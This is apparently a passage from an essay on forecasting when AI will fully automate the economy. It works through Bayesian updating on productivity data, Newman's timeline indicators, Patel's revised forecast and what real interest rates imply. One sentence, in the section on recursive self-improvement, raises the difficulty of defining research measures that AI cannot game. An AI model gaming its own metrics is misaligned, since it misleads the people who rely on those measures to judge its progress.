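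For each project, the company would record which tasks AI did and count every human hour, from the first plan through review to any repairs over the following months. Assessors who didn't know which model a team had used would judge the results. Counting all the hours would capture work that moves to review and avoid the problem of timing people who run several agents at once.

The number of projects needed depends on how much the hours they take vary. Suppose the logarithm of a project's hours has a standard deviation of 0.8, so that a project one standard deviation above the typical one takes 2.2 times as long. Each group would then need about 60 projects for an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 1.5 between the two models. For an uplift of 1.1, each would need about 1,100, which is more than most companies could manage.

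Kwa's formula makes a prediction that such a trial could test. If AI does a share *f*₁ of the work with the older model and *f*₂ with the newer one, weighting tasks by the time they take a person, the newer model should raise output per hour by a factor of

$$\frac{1-f_1}{1-f_2}$$

If AI's share of the work rises from 50% to 75%, for example, the human hours per project should halve. If they fall by only a fifth, the rise in AI's share overstates the gain. The time records would then show whether people spent the hours they were expected to save on directing the AI, checking its work or redoing it.

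## How far an observation should move a forecast

An economist and an AI researcher can agree on every figure in a productivity report and still draw opposite conclusions from it. They can use Bayes' rule to find where they disagree, because it requires each of them to state how probable those figures would be if full automation were near and how probable they would be if it were distant.

### A worked example

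The probabilities in this example are illustrative. An observer thinks a near and a distant date for full automation of the economy are equally likely. Productivity then grows by close to 2% over a year.

If output follows automation closely, growth should already be speeding up when full automation is near. Growth of 2% might then have a probability of 0.2 if full automation is near and 0.8 if it is distant. Observing it would lower the chance of a near date from 50% to 20% (0.2/(0.2 + 0.8)). If early effects are weak whether the date is near or distant, as convexity implies, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.8, and the same observation would lower the chance only to 47%.

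An observer who can't decide between these two accounts can give each of them a weight of one half, which makes four combinations:

| Date | Link from automation to output | Chance before | Probability of 2% growth | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Close | 25% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Near | Weak at first | 25% | 0.7 | 28% |
| Distant | Close | 25% | 0.8 | 32% |
| Distant | Weak at first | 25% | 0.8 | 32% |

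The chance of a near date falls to 36% (8% + 28%). The observer's confidence that early effects are weak rises from 50% to 60% (28% + 32%), because an ordinary year was more likely overall if they were weak.

Much of the disagreement about dates therefore comes from disagreement about the link from automation to output. Suppose two people both start with a forecast of 50%, but the first is 90% sure that the link is close and the second is 90% sure that it is weak at first. After seeing the same year of growth, the first is at 24% and the second at 45%, though neither has made a mistake. A trial that showed whether hours saved on separate tasks add up might bring their forecasts closer together than another year of national accounts would.

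Repeating the observation helps less than it seems to. Someone who cut the odds by the same factor after each of five such years would reach 5%. Updating all four combinations every year gives 20%, because the first few years nearly eliminate a near date with a close link, and later years then say little about what is left. (In reality the 0.7 should also fall as a near date approaches.)

A boom would move the forecast more than the absence of one does. If growth came in well above 2%, the observer with equal weights would go from 50% to 73%, a rise of 23 points, compared with a fall of 14 points without a boom.

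### Three common errors

A common error is to treat related indicators as independent. Suppose output, labour productivity and TFP all grow at their usual rates, and an observer who believes in a close link applies the ratio of 0.2 to 0.8 three times. The chance of a near date drops to 1.5%, when applying the ratio once would give 20%. But all three figures are calculated from output, and if hours worked barely change, the first two are almost the same number. The overlapping indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker could be double-counted in the same way. An observer should ask how probable the second figure was given the hypothesis *and* the first figure. If that probability is close to 1 under both hypotheses, the second figure adds almost nothing.

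People also choose the indicator after seeing the data. Suppose an indicator has a 30% chance of looking high if the date is near and a 10% chance if it is distant. A high reading then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and raises the probability of a near date from 50% to 75%. If someone instead looks through ten such indicators, all independent, and reports one that is high, the chance of finding at least one is 97% if the date is near (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and 65% if it is distant (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The ratio is then only 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Sceptics can make the same error by searching for a flat series, and naming the indicators in advance prevents it in both cases.

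The most important error in reading productivity data is to treat the absence of a boom as strong evidence when a boom would be unlikely so far under either hypothesis. Its absence would be much stronger evidence against a near date for full automation in 2030 than it is today. Suppose that the chance of a boom is 10% by the end of 2026, 40% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030 if the date is near, but 1%, 2% and 3% if it is distant. Starting from even odds, the absence of a boom would lower the probability of a near date to 48% at the end of 2026, 38% at the end of 2028 and 17% at the end of 2030.

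Ordinary growth does count against forecasts that predict an early boom, such as Jones and Tonetti's fast case.

### Newman's indicators from January 2025

Few forecasters have said in advance what would change their minds. Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, did so by describing the slowest and the fastest paths to AGI that he found defensible, then listing what would distinguish them. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, so his date is close to a cost date for the whole economy. His main signs of the fast path were:

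- reasoning models keep improving, and their gains spread to tasks without clear right answers;
- AI can do work that depends on a company's own context, such as drafting its next marketing campaign;
- agents stay on course for hours, and people use them for longer and longer tasks;
- a larger model brings a broad advance in knowledge and ability, preferably before the end of 2025;
- spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically;
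- at least one breakthrough a year matches the first reasoning models in importance, probably including a way for AI to keep learning as it works.

Newman expected that if AGI were only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Even then, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

Spending clearly meets the test. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. The larger model seems to have come late, at least at OpenAI, where pretraining loss began to fall quickly only in early 2026.

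Agents have passed too, and they show why the likelihood ratio matters. The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. That low score was only weak evidence against a near date, because Newman had predicted poor or mixed results for agents that year on both the slow and the fast path. The predictions for 2026 differed. On the slow path, people would still be announcing the "year of the agent" after 2030, so the rise to 41.3% by November favours the fast path.

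AI still falls short mainly on work that depends on messy, real-world context. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviews experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that models still struggle with such complex work, and calls the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. There is also little sign of a breakthrough in continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who now expects AGI soon, still says models lack basic learning abilities.

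Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it. METR's study of Anthropic has since given outsiders a partial view. On the slow path, AI makes researchers only about twice as productive. Cotra calculates that METR's central estimate implies a considerably larger gain, but the low end of METR's range would fit the slow path.

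The record counts heavily against the slow path as Newman described it. It doesn't confirm the fast path, on which he expected nearly all the signs by now, because two important ones are missing. The signs that did appear aren't fully independent, since better models improve several of them at once. Newman chose the two paths as extremes, so evidence against the slow one leaves open everything in between.

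Newman also warned against reading too much into slow adoption, because regulation and entrenched interests could hold AI back in most of the economy without slowing AI development. He made an exception for inertia, because if companies don't bother to adopt AI that fits poorly into their work, the AI may still be too inflexible to replace people.

Other forecasters' views have swung back and forth since he wrote. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short forecasts spread in early 2025, fell out of favour later that year and returned in early 2026, while AI itself improved "gradually but relentlessly". Bayes' rule limits how much movement to expect in a forecast. If a forecaster follows it, the squared changes in their probability, added up until the question is settled, average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. That is 0.25 for a forecaster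 who starts at 50%. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 45% and up to 80% again reaches 0.335 before the question is settled. A careful forecaster can move this much on one question, but someone who does so on question after question is overreacting to the news.

### Patel's change of forecast

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away.

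Patel cites METR's study and OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, whose heaviest AI users increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. But the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In 2024, models could solve hardly any high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions.

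Whether this bears on other tasks depends on what made mathematics easy for AI. A computer can check many proofs automatically, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord finds very little evidence that AI can ask important new questions or open up new fields. He points out that there are more possible one-line mathematical statements than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove anything instantly would need good judgement about what to prove.

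Patel replies that AI research needs less of that judgement than mathematics does. AI companies want methods that work, whether or not they lead to new theory, and they can measure whether a method works. Persistence and broad knowledge of neighbouring fields, which helped AI in mathematics, would then be enough for much of the research.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests pretraining loss and how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Loss is a weaker guide than this implies, because it didn't reflect most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. New games are a broader test, but each attempt takes more time and computing power than checking a proof.

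Even Newman's slow path included ever more impressive scores in mathematics, with little benefit for work that lacks clear answers. Success at mathematics was therefore likely on either of his two paths and is weak evidence about such work. But on the slow path, AI would also find it especially hard to solve problems that take people more than a few hours, and a solution to a Millennium Prize problem is strong evidence against that.

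Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He doesn't claim that the skill carries over directly to other tasks, but expects AI to improve at them through AI research, which he thinks will make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. This extra step makes progress in mathematics weaker evidence that full automation is near. Suppose this progress raises someone's estimate of the chance that AI research will soon be automated from 40% to 60%, and they think automated research would have a 50% chance of quickly producing AI that can do all other work. Their estimate of the chance of full automation soon through this route then rises by 10 percentage points rather than 20.

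Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still later than Patel's own.

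### Real interest rates

Investors have money at stake on long-run economic growth, so bond prices might reflect their forecasts of it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise sharply if investors expect AI to cause explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, which pushes rates up too. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

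The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

*r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, 1% growth gives an interest rate of 2%, and 30% growth gives 31%.

Actual rates are far below that. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of this year's rise in real yields to an inflation shock. A month earlier, the ten-year equivalent had sold at 2.438% (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026). Together the two yields imply a real rate of about 3.2% a year from 2036 to 2056 ((30 × 2.973 − 10 × 2.438)/20), so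 investors don't seem to expect an explosion in those decades either.

But investors could give explosive growth a real chance without moving rates much. A bond is worth most to people in futures where they are poor, so the futures without an explosion dominate its price. With θ = 1, the yield on a bond that pays out after *T* years is

$$r_T = \rho - \frac{1}{T}\ln E\!\left[\frac{C_0}{C_T}\right]$$

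where *C*₀ is consumption today and *C*_T is consumption in year *T*. Suppose growth is 2% a year for 20 years and then either stays at 2% or jumps to 30%. The 30-year yield depends on the chance that investors give to the jump:

| Chance of explosive growth from year 20 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance adds only a third of a percentage point, which ordinary movements in interest rates would easily hide. So current yields are good evidence that investors are not confident of an explosion within 20 years, but we can't tell from them whether investors see a 10% chance or none. Halperin takes a similar view in Beckworth's interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thinks rates are evidence against growth of 10% or 30% soon, but that even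 5% growth would be hard to infer from them.

The evidence that expected growth moves real rates is mixed. Chow and colleagues compared real rates with professional growth forecasts across many countries and found that rates were, on average, about half a percentage point higher for each additional point of expected growth. At that slope, 30% growth would imply a real rate of about 17%, still far above today's. However, the forecasts explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and usually less than 10%. None of them was for growth anywhere near 30%.

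Older data give less support for a link between growth and real interest rates. Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) reports a correlation of 0.42 between countries' average growth and real rates over 30 years, but the correlation turns negative when Australia is excluded. *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, which uses US data mostly from 1890 to 2016, finds no positive link between productivity and real rates. Chow and colleagues object that historical studies usually have to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, and that these estimates can be badly wrong. They avoid the problem by using inflation-protected bonds, which have only a few decades of data.

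Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Yields would normally rise if the releases had led investors to expect transformative AI sooner. Investors may have found the releases disappointing or become less worried about extinction. They may also have become more uncertain about growth, which makes safe bonds more attractive.

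The theory also has exceptions. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI could create goods so much better than today's that a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future. People would then save more, and rates could fall as AGI approached. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between interest rates and growth, though the fear of extinction would still raise rates. By contrast, in Maresca's (2025) model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete for wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough.

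Investors may also be wrong. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish presented low interest rates as a sign either that transformative AI is decades away or that markets are badly underestimating it. Bond traders also read the productivity reports, and if they expect ordinary growth because growth has been ordinary, treating low rates and slow growth as separate evidence for a distant date counts the same evidence twice.

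Higher interest rates would also be ambiguous. Halperin thinks technology companies are probably already raising rates by borrowing to build data centres. This borrowing shows that a few companies expect to profit from data centres, which is a much weaker belief than expecting the whole economy to grow by 30% a year.

Interest rates also respond to growth, not to what machines can do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if nothing else changed. Spread over 30 years, that gain would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth and 0.3 to 0.6 points to the real interest rate. Even if investors were certain that machines would soon do all office work, bond yields would look much as they do now if those investors also believed that weak links would limit growth.
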